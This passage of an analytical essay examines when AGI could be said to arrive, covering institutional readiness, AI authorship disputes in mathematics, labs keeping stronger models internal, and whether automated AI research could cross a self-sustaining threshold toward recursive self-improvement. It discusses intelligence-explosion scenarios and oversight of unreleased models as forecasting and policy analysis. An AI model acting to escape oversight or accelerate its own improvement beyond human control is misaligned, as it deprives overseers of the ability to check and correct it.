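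Amarda Shehu, an AI researcher and the chief AI officer of George Mason University in Virginia, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that we will recognise AGI only in retrospect. But in *Beyond the AGI Spectacle* she describes a different kind of arrival, in which people hand over more and more decisions to systems whose reasoning they can no longer fully trace, check or override. For example, nobody can say at which step email software stopped being a tool. It first filtered spam, then decided which messages were important, then suggested replies, and can now handle a whole exchange.

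In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, Shehu defines AGI by power rather than capability. But a system needn't be very intelligent to make decisions that nobody can trace. A large enough collection of narrow programs for admissions, prices and hiring could meet her description without any of them being general. What she describes may matter more than AGI in the usual sense, but it is a different thing, since either could happen without the other.

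She also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what is slow. At her university, suppliers add AI features to existing software overnight, while a new curriculum takes years and a new policy must go through committees. Staff may use a feature long before anyone decides whether they should. If this is common, slow diffusion protects people less than Narayanan and Kapoor hope, because the use of AI can spread faster than the ability to oversee it.

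## The view that AGI arrives when institutions are ready for it

At Amarda Shehu's university, AI features spread faster than anyone could decide how to oversee them. If that is common, whether people can cope with AI may matter more than when it reaches some level of ability. Those who think so often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that AGI has arrived once society recognises it as AGI. The second is that companies should release AGI only when society is ready for it. The third is that we should measure readiness rather than capability. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. For example, society might recognise AGI while being unprepared for it, or be prepared for a system that nobody calls AGI.

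### AGI as an institutional fact

Comparing AGI with money helps explain the claim about recognition. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle contrasts a pocket knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a twenty-euro note, which works as money only because people accept it as such. He calls facts that depend on such acceptance institutional facts. Their general form is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, certain pieces of paper (X) count as money (Y) in the eurozone (C).

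People create institutional facts through declarations, which make something true by presenting it as true. A chair ends a meeting by saying that it is over. Declarations can also be informal. If colleagues keep saying that they can't decide anything until Sally arrives, they have made Sally the boss. Searle thinks that every such status carries rights, duties or permissions, and lasts only while people continue to treat it as real.

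On this account, a system such as Astra might count as AGI in a contract, a law or public debate. *The AGI Paradox* takes this view, arguing that AGI's status rests on collective agreement and that if most experts agree AGI has arrived, then for practical purposes it has.

The best argument for this view is that more evidence often fails to settle whether a system is AGI. In 2023 a team at Microsoft claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives one reason such arguments don't end. People differ so much in ability, education and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, so calling a system "human-level" is a sociological comparison.

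In Searle's terms, Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" looks like a failed declaration. Too few people accepted it, and it gave nobody any rights or duties, since Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. A status that carries no rights or duties would hardly be an institutional fact. If a future law gave AGI legal consequences, the courts would decide what counted as AGI under that law.

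But agreement can give a system only the status of AGI, not the abilities. If every government declared a pocket calculator to be AGI, it still couldn't write a letter. *The Participation Game* (2023) points out that every category is a social product, even the category of gravity, although gravity itself doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Whether a system can do most cognitive work doesn't depend on what anyone thinks either.

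Even some social facts don't need recognition. The philosopher Åsa Burman (2018) discusses the objection that an economy can be in recession without anyone knowing it. In December 2008, the economists who date American recessions announced that one had begun in December 2007. By then, people had been losing their jobs for a year. If AGI is more like a recession than a banknote, which is money only because people accept it, then recognition marks only when people noticed AGI. *The AGI Paradox* concedes part of this, accepting that agreement can coordinate action but can't settle what intelligence is.

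It also matters whose recognition counts. "Society" and "most experts" are different groups, and in September 2026 the people making declarations were company executives. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that whoever sets the definition also determines when people can say that AGI has arrived, and that saying so can raise a company's value or bring regulation into force. It recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, who stands to gain, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. Brockman's and Huang's declarations do badly on these questions. They may still be true, but this is a good reason not to treat them as settling the matter for everyone else.

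### Preparing before release

Institutions need to prepare before AGI is released mainly because they may have very little time afterwards. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, bases this argument on growth rates. Each year companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI models, and each unit of it can run about ten times as many copies of a model at a given level of ability, so the total number of copies they can run grows about 25-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

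People's decisions wouldn't speed up by the same factor. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. At that pace, a treaty that took three years to negotiate would come into force after 30 years of new technology. The forecast depends on the growth rates of 2025 continuing until AI rivals human researchers, and on how much of research is thinking rather than waiting for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development to speed up much less than mathematics.

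MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if superintelligent AI does what we want, we can leave some problems to it, such as nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. But a small group might use less advanced AI to seize power before there is any superintelligence to ask for help. Training officials and replacing leaders can also take years, however good the advice. And some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree now to share it, whereas a country that had already won would have no reason to agree.

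None of this requires a ban on release, but some writers want one. Jerome Glenn (2026), a futurist who chairs a panel on AGI for the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, wants national licensing systems and a UN agency in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet. He also proposes international certification and an observatory to warn governments early. He argues that the effects may be irreversible. For example, nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it.

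OpenAI has taken these steps in a different order. On 9 September 2026, six days after the company launched Astra, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a new stage in AI's capabilities demanded new policy. He said OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules. A critic could fairly ask why OpenAI didn't wait for these rules before launching Astra if it considers them necessary. The usual answer is that Congress might take years, and competitors wouldn't wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse see the same difficulty between countries. They suggest making release conditional on safety tests, but think this would probably need international agreement, because otherwise it would favour countries that didn't require the tests.

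Waiting can also delay readiness, because people learn to manage a technology partly by using it. Schools could hardly have written a sensible policy on chatbots before pupils started using them. Releasing a system to a few organisations first, as OpenAI did with Astra, is one compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting the period of rapid progress earlier might help if that spread it over more years and slowed its fastest phase.

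### Miles Brundage's warning

Miles Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, and his team worked on policies to help the company and society prepare (Fortune, 2024). He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. He wrote that no leading laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial.

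Brundage meant readiness to develop, deploy and govern "increasingly capable AI systems" safely, securely and beneficially, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. Readiness in this sense is never final, since a country could be ready for this year's systems and unready for next year's. Brundage also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. Someone who starts training a year before a marathon isn't ready to run it but may well be on track. Judging whether society is on track requires forecasting how fast both AI and institutions will change.

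His statement was a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is now two years old. But he knew OpenAI's preparations from the inside, and he was admitting that the work he had been advising on was unfinished. The Independent's *The world is not ready for the next huge development in AI* reports his view that readiness would depend on regulation and on the culture around safety, neither of which can be measured by testing a model.

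The best case for measuring institutions' readiness is that the same model can be harmless in a hospital that checks its advice and dangerous in one that doesn't. A government also has little control over the abilities of a foreign company's model, but it can improve its own courts and train its officials.

Shehu, in a paper for a computing journal, proposes a measure called absorption capacity, the rate at which people and organisations can take in AI while keeping meaningful oversight of it. The rate matters because an inspector who looked only at the quality of the checks would miss a growing backlog. If a hospital adopts ten new uses of AI a month and can properly check only six, after a year it will have 48 unchecked uses, even if its checks are as good as they were at the start.

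### What readiness would consist of

Writers on readiness mostly name the same few requirements. Shehu emphasises people's ability to verify and understand AI decisions. S. Yash Kalash, in *The Abundance Paradox*, asks who will be responsible when AGI causes harm, and how people will get an income if work no longer provides one. His options include a universal basic income and public wealth funds, financed by taxes on computing power or AGI profits. Glenn wants secure systems and international agreements. Brundage also thought international cooperation was essential, and warned that racing against China would encourage companies to cut corners on safety.

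Some of these requirements are much easier to measure than others:

| Requirement | What people could measure | What they couldn't know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to verify AI decisions | The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch, and how long they take | Whether reviewers would catch errors nobody thought to plant |
| Assigned liability | Whether a law, ruling or contract settles who pays for a given harm | How courts will treat new kinds of harm |
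| Support for workers | How much lost pay benefits replace, and how soon | Whether the system could cope if millions lost their jobs at once |
| Security | How organisations do in staged attacks, and how fast they fix flaws | Whether a more capable attacker would succeed |
| International coordination | Which states have joined agreements and allow inspections | Whether they would comply when it was costly |

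Support for workers is the easiest requirement to measure, because governments already collect most of the figures. International coordination is the hardest, because only a crisis really tests a treaty. A good result on one requirement can't make up for a bad result on another, since generous benefits don't protect a power grid. Measuring readiness instead of capability also doesn't settle where to draw the line, because somebody would still have to decide what results were good enough.

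Existing readiness scales don't solve the problem either, because they suit one technology with one purpose. NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when a system has worked on a real mission. Innovation Fund Denmark, a public research funder, adapted the idea into societal readiness levels, which run from identifying a social problem to proving a solution in the society it is meant for. A general-purpose model could be at level 9 for translating emails and level 3 for diagnosing patients.

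Other scales rate countries, including the consultancy Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Both mainly measure how well placed a country is to benefit from AI. Oxford Insights ranked the United States first in 2024, the year Brundage said the world wasn't ready. The ranking and his statement could both be correct, because a ranking only compares countries with each other, and the top country may still be badly prepared.

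UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which Glenn wants his proposed observatory to draw on, comes closer to what he and Brundage have in mind. It examines a country's laws and institutions as well as its technology. It produces a report on where the country should improve, but doesn't set a threshold for AGI readiness.

### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, AI's capabilities arrived before institutions were ready for them. In 2026 AI became able to solve major open problems, but mathematicians had not yet agreed who should count as the author of such a proof or what a paper should disclose about AI's role.

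In May, OpenAI's paper on a famous geometry problem of Paul Erdős listed only "OpenAI" as its author. Most publishers don't allow AI tools as authors because a tool can't take responsibility for a paper, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Fortnow accepted the company as the author in this case. But he thinks a model becomes a tool when its makers release it, so an outsider who solved another problem with a released model, even with a single prompt, shouldn't have to add OpenAI as a co-author.

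In June a group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, asking researchers to disclose the tools they use, remain responsible for correctness and affirm that authors are human, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*. The International Mathematical Union planned to endorse it, Leila Sloman reported in Scientific American. Several mathematicians refused to sign because they would sometimes credit an AI system with a valid proof. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the human authorship rule as a political position and doesn't claim that it follows from the concept of an author. Meanwhile, according to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, many journals were receiving large numbers of AI-written papers and still had to decide how to assess them.

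The best-known protest came on 11 September, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to Joseph Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026). Twenty-five Fields medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using those problems as benchmarks, because they see solving a problem as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They also complained, according to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), that some results had been announced too hastily for anyone to write up the proof properly, draw out its new ideas or credit earlier work. They feared for the training of students, who develop as researchers by struggling with problems themselves.

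The medallists were also in a hurry, and Terence Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that they hadn't had time to consult as widely as the Leiden group. Within a week their statement had over 7,000 signatures. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that their objections would look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before, for example by accepting computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb.

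The habit of disclosing AI use spread within months, mostly without binding rules. In September, Hendrik De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked a week of new papers in two fields for statements on AI, and set out to remind authors politely of their responsibility to report their methods. In late October, William Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, still urged journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*. The dispute about credit continued, with OpenAI signing papers as a company and Anthropic listing its model Claude as an author.

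Authorship fits Searle's account very well because it is a status that carries a duty to answer for mistakes, and mathematicians can decide who or what may hold it. Whether AI can prove theorems is a different kind of question. A computer can check a proof line by line, and the result doesn't depend on any journal's policy. It would therefore be odd to say that AI couldn't do mathematics until the profession had agreed on rules for disclosing its use.

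The case also suggests that institutions need more than the ability to verify AI's results to be ready for it. Mathematicians can check those results more reliably than almost anyone else, but they were still unprepared in 2026 because they also have to train students, share credit and explain ideas to one another. They could work out the rules afterwards because a wrongly credited theorem rarely injures anyone, whereas the same delay in a hospital would do far more harm.

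### Models that companies keep to themselves

Mathematicians could at least react to results they had seen. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be safely released, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If one of these models could do the full range of cognitive work that people do, would AGI have arrived while it was still unreleased?

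If a developer built an AGI and kept it secret, AGI would exist under a capability definition. It would not have arrived if arrival requires society's recognition, because society can't recognise a system it has never seen. Giving capability and release separate dates would remove part of this disagreement.

But an internal model can affect people outside the company. OpenAI credited its proposed Navier–Stokes proof to a model stronger than Astra, so a system that outsiders couldn't use was already making news in mathematics. In his 2024 farewell message, Brundage told colleagues that decisions about internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of its models, would become increasingly important. If people wait until a model's release to ask whether society is ready for it, a company can avoid the question by never releasing the model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal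 does not make it safe.

Secrecy also leaves the company to decide alone whether everyone else is ready. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same rhetorical strategy in essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about AI's future, and asks what institutions would let outsiders contest the authority of their companies. One possibility is outside audits of AI companies, which are promoted by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, now run by Brundage (Lawfare, *Miles Brundage*). To contest a company's judgment about readiness, auditors would need to see models that it has no plans to release.

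### When a dangerous system meets an unprepared society

If AGI could arrive only where institutions were ready, then a system able to attack a power grid wouldn't be AGI in a country with weak courts and untrained officials. The country could put off AGI forever by leaving its institutions unprepared, and the places in most danger would seem furthest from AGI. Nobody could express the fear that AGI will come too soon, because the definition rules out AGI arriving before institutions are ready.

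The main writers on readiness avoid this problem because they treat readiness as a condition for using AGI, not as part of what AGI is. Glenn warns of what could happen if AGI arrives before regulation does, which makes sense only if the two are separate events. Similarly, an aircraft without a safety certificate can still fly and crash, but an airline may not sell seats on it. Shehu does tie AGI's arrival to institutions, but on her account AGI arrives as they lose the power to check what AI does.

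This reply answers the objection, but it means we can't use readiness to determine when AGI arrives. Governments also still need to know what to be ready for, since checks that are adequate for a model that drafts letters are useless against one that breaks into computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse emphasise preparation, but they want a capability threshold as well. They worry that if each advance is modest, people will never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI automating 50% of the labour of machine learning researchers. The 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on short research tasks doesn't show that AI is close to this trigger, because much of a researcher's labour goes into projects that take weeks.

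## Can gradual progress cross a real threshold?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about a long series of modest advances resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for "heap". One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. But if that is always true, a million grains aren't a heap either.

Successive AI models form a similar series. By METR's measure, GPT-3.5 could do programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The figure was 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Many other models came out in between, some only slightly better than the one before. It would be unsound to argue that no model will ever be AGI because GPT-3.5 wasn't and no small improvement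 makes the difference. If we started from a system that everyone accepts as AGI and took away a little ability at a time, the same reasoning would "prove" that GPT-3.5 was AGI, which contradicts the argument's first premise.

Philosophers disagree about where the mistake lies. Some think truth comes in degrees. Suppose 10,000 grains are definitely a heap, and each grain makes "this is a heap" truer by one ten-thousandth. Then each step of the argument is almost true, but 10,000 tiny errors add up to a false conclusion. Timothy Williamson thinks instead that one particular grain makes the heap, although nobody can know which. Kit Fine developed a third account, in which people could make the word "heap" precise in many acceptable ways, and something is definitely a heap if it counts as one on all of them.

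Fine's account suits AGI well because the rival definitions are attempts to make the term precise. GPT-2 fails every serious definition, and a system that met them all would be AGI whichever we preferred. Astra seems to be in between. It easily meets Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, but nobody has shown that it meets the one Hendrycks and colleagues set. All three accounts still allow clear cases on both sides of the blurred region, and those cases can differ as much as a grain of sand and a dune.

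The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, as the destination of a drive from Chicago. At the start, "the Bay Area" is precise enough for the travelers to choose a road. Near the end, they can start to argue about whether they have arrived, because people draw the region's edge in different places. They can still be sure that San Francisco is in the Bay Area and Chicago is not.

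The comparison also suggests that disputes about the definition of AGI should grow as AI approaches it. They did grow in September 2026, but that is weak evidence that AGI is near, because announcements by famous executives also start arguments, and people were already arguing about GPT-4 in 2023.

However, nothing happens to a car when it crosses the edge of the Bay Area. Whether anything happens when AI crosses some level of ability depends on causes, and analyzing a vague word can't reveal them.

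### Neutrons and brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI will probably cross at least one very important threshold. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use nuclear fission to explain how a smooth change can have a dramatic result. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. After n generations, the number of neutrons is kⁿ times the starting number.

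| Factor k | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% of the neutrons | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.01 | 110% | 2.7 times as many | about 21,000 times as many |

An engineer can raise k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, from 0.99 to 1.01 by adding a little uranium. Each neutron behaves as it did before, but the reaction now grows instead of dying out. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a "threshold effect" when a small change in a smooth quantity causes a large change in the outcome. Unlike the point at which grains of sand become a heap, this threshold is exact and would exist even if nobody had a word for it.

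The table also shows that the threshold is hard to notice at first. After ten generations, the two reactions differ by only about a fifth, so someone who watched for that long and saw nothing dramatic would have learned little about which side of the threshold the reaction was on. Real chain reactions don't grow forever, because the uranium heats up and expands, or runs out, until the factor falls below 1.

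Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is the human brain. It has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger, and our ancestors' brains grew to that size in small steps. Yet humans can do things chimpanzees can't, such as travel to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that at some point a small increase in the same kind of brain made an enormous difference, and they think the same could happen with AI. They admit that nobody knows what made the difference in humans, so nobody can tell how far AI is from a similar point. They say AI might lack a single ingredient, such as lasting memory, and improve abruptly once somebody supplies it.

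The research group AI Impacts finds this argument weak. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not space travel. A process that had selected for science and engineering all along might have produced chimp-sized brains that were fairly good at them, with no sudden jump. Humans may also owe their success less to cleverer individuals than to language, which lets a population build on each person's inventions. If so, the moon landings are weak evidence of what a somewhat larger AI model could do. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this, noting that AI has had some knowledge of language and science from the beginning, so those may not be thresholds for it.

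Their better candidate is the point at which AI can build smarter AI, because feedback loops often cause threshold effects. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely become strong enough to dominate everything else. Both claims are true of feedback loops in general. To know which applies to AI, we need its equivalent of k.

### A multiplication factor for AI research

Suppose AI does all the research at a company whose supply of chips stays the same. Each time researchers double the efficiency of the AI software, the company can run twice as much AI on its chips, so it has twice as much research labour. Meanwhile, good ideas get harder to find. Let each doubling take d times as much research as the one before. Then

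time for the next doubling = (d / 2) × time for the last doubling

The multiplication factor is therefore 2/d. Progress speeds up if d is below 2, because research labour then grows faster than the difficulty of the research, and slows down if d is above 2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Difficulty d | Factor 2/d | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
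| 1.8 | 1.11 | 6.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2.2 | 0.91 | 16 years | 41 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. In the first stage, the fastest company in the table takes less than half as long as the slowest, which would be important but not bizarre. In the second stage, it is 18 times as fast. If d stayed at 1.8 forever, the formula would give an infinite number of doublings within ten years. That can't happen, so d would eventually have to rise as the software approached the limits of the chips.

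The model shows that AI research could have a real threshold, as fission does, but it doesn't determine the value of d. Researchers usually estimate a related number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Since d = 2^(1/r), r above 1 means d below 2. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. These put d between 1.2 and 5.7, with a median of about 1.8. The median is on the explosive side of the threshold, but the range is wide and includes values well to either side. The estimates also come from human research, where ideas, budgets and staff all grew together, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress was due to the researchers.

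Computing power makes the answer still less certain. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. If a company doubles its research labour without buying more chips, it may just have twice as many researchers waiting for the same machines. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies. In one of their two models, extra labour could easily make up for a shortage of chips, but in the other, which took into account that frontier experiments keep getting larger, it could hardly do so at all. If the second model is right, the loop in the table would weaken quickly even with d at 1.8.

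The best estimates available in 2025 were compatible with both a runaway feedback loop in AI research and one that dies out. That August, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months, but that significant disagreement remained.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's agents are automating more of its research, but gradually and unevenly. Working without human intervention, they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the success rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

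The agents probably improved less than these figures suggest, or at least the figures can't show how much they improved. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed during the year. If researchers learned to give agents the tasks they do well, the success rate would have risen even without a better model. But researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

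Success also depends on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. This matters for the multiplication factor because research is a chain of different tasks. In an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expected the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become a bottleneck, and it named computing power as another. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

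By November there were signs that the agents were contributing ideas too. Researchers who spoke to OpenAI for its report credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. This is better evidence that respondents were enthusiastic about the agents than that the agents sped up their work, because the choice was hypothetical and programmers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

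### How much faster is Anthropic?

For the loop, the speed of progress matters more than the number of tasks that agents complete. The best evidence on speed comes from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the increase, and guessed that AI's help explained about 80% of it.

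If both estimates are right, Anthropic would have progressed at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and AI raised this to 1.9. But the 1.9 figure depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers.

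METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR did report that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on the multiplication factor, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

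Even if the figure of 1.9 were certain, it wouldn't show that the loop had passed its threshold. It measures the speed of progress, whereas the multiplication factor determines whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. A company that adopts a good tool might double its pace once and then stay at that pace for years. In a runaway loop, the pace would keep rising, for example from 1.9 times the old rate this year to 4 times next year and 10 times the year after. One year of data can't distinguish these two cases, just as ten generations of neutrons can't show whether a chain reaction has passed its threshold.

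The acceleration was faster than some well-informed people had forecast. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. This assumes that AI will learn to do the hardest parts of research as quickly as it learned the easier parts, which OpenAI's results by type of task give some reason to doubt.

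Anthropic's own threshold shows how a sorites problem can arise. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Nothing in the world changes between a speedup of 1.97 and one of 2. Anthropic chose 2 because it needed some number, whereas physics determines the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself.

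### Do abilities appear suddenly?

AI may also cross thresholds without any feedback loop, if new abilities appear abruptly as models improve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and they collected many examples. On some arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this.

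Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from how people score the models. For example, a test might ask for a sum with a five-digit answer and give credit only if all five digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent, it passes with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the pass rate goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. The model's accuracy per digit improves steadily, but someone who sees only the pass rate would think it had suddenly learned to add. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp jumps in arithmetic mostly disappeared. They also made ordinary image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more strictly.

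This is a good objection to the claim that something mysterious happens inside the model. But the jump can still be real for the people who use it, because strict scoring is often appropriate. One wrong digit, for example, makes an invoice wrong. The effect is stronger for longer jobs. If a project has 100 steps and a mistake in any one of them ruins it, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of its projects, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90%. An employer might sensibly refuse the first agent and hire the second.

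The programmer Simon Willison seems to have noticed an effect like this in late 2025. Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had become incrementally better in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems became solvable. This is one expert's impression, but it is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

Some jumps in performance also remain under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on certain tasks models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a particular level, even when the researchers used continuous measures. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that first memorised sums and much later, quite abruptly, learned to do new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking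 via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), they showed that the mechanism for doing the sums had been forming gradually inside the network before its test results improved.

Researchers can predict a jump if they know which smooth quantity to track, such as accuracy per step, and can use it to forecast when whole projects will start to succeed. Often they identify the right quantity only afterwards. A definition of AGI that requires ten abilities at once is a strict test, like the five-digit sum, so a system could improve steadily for years and then suddenly meet the definition when its last weak ability reached the required level.

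### Measuring jumps in years

AI Impacts measures discontinuities, or sudden jumps in progress, in years, so that we can compare a jump in chess with a jump in the speed of ships. It picks a measure, draws the past trend, and sees how far a single advance rises above it. It then calculates how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement. In computer chess, for example, it finds a discontinuity in 2007 worth slightly more than five years of earlier progress.

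Jumps worth more than ten years of earlier progress are rare on measures that people care about. An early count by AI Impacts had verified only about five. Its later, much larger survey found ten events that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, including the first transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons. But AI Impacts had searched for the most dramatic cases in history, and these ten involved a tiny fraction of all the technologies that people have improved.

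The method excludes the first appearance of a new kind of thing. The first scooter took the number of scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate but isn't important in itself. AI Impacts argues that an important change should also show up in a broader measure that already had a trend. The first AGI would likewise take the number of AGI systems from zero to one, so its arrival alone would not be evidence of a jump. It would be a jump if it suddenly raised a broader measure, such as the amount of research completed per dollar.

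AI Impacts concluded from this low base rate that a large discontinuity around AGI was unlikely, though it considered the question open. Its reasoning applies best to single inventions. AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only slightly faster than the last. A loop like the one in the table above, with d at 1.8, could transform AI within a decade without a single jump that stood out from the trend just before it, so a low rate of discontinuities is a weak argument against such a loop.

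The method also applies to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate implies that the company made about two years of progress, at its earlier rate, in one year. That put it about one year ahead of its old trend, which is a small departure by AI Impacts' standards and well below the 2007 jump in chess.

### Thirty-two famous problems

The same method gives a very different result in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a year was four. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) reports that 95 of the 300 most-discussed problems were resolved in 2026, and that AI contributed to 88 of those solutions.

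The size of the jump depends on how one draws the past trend:

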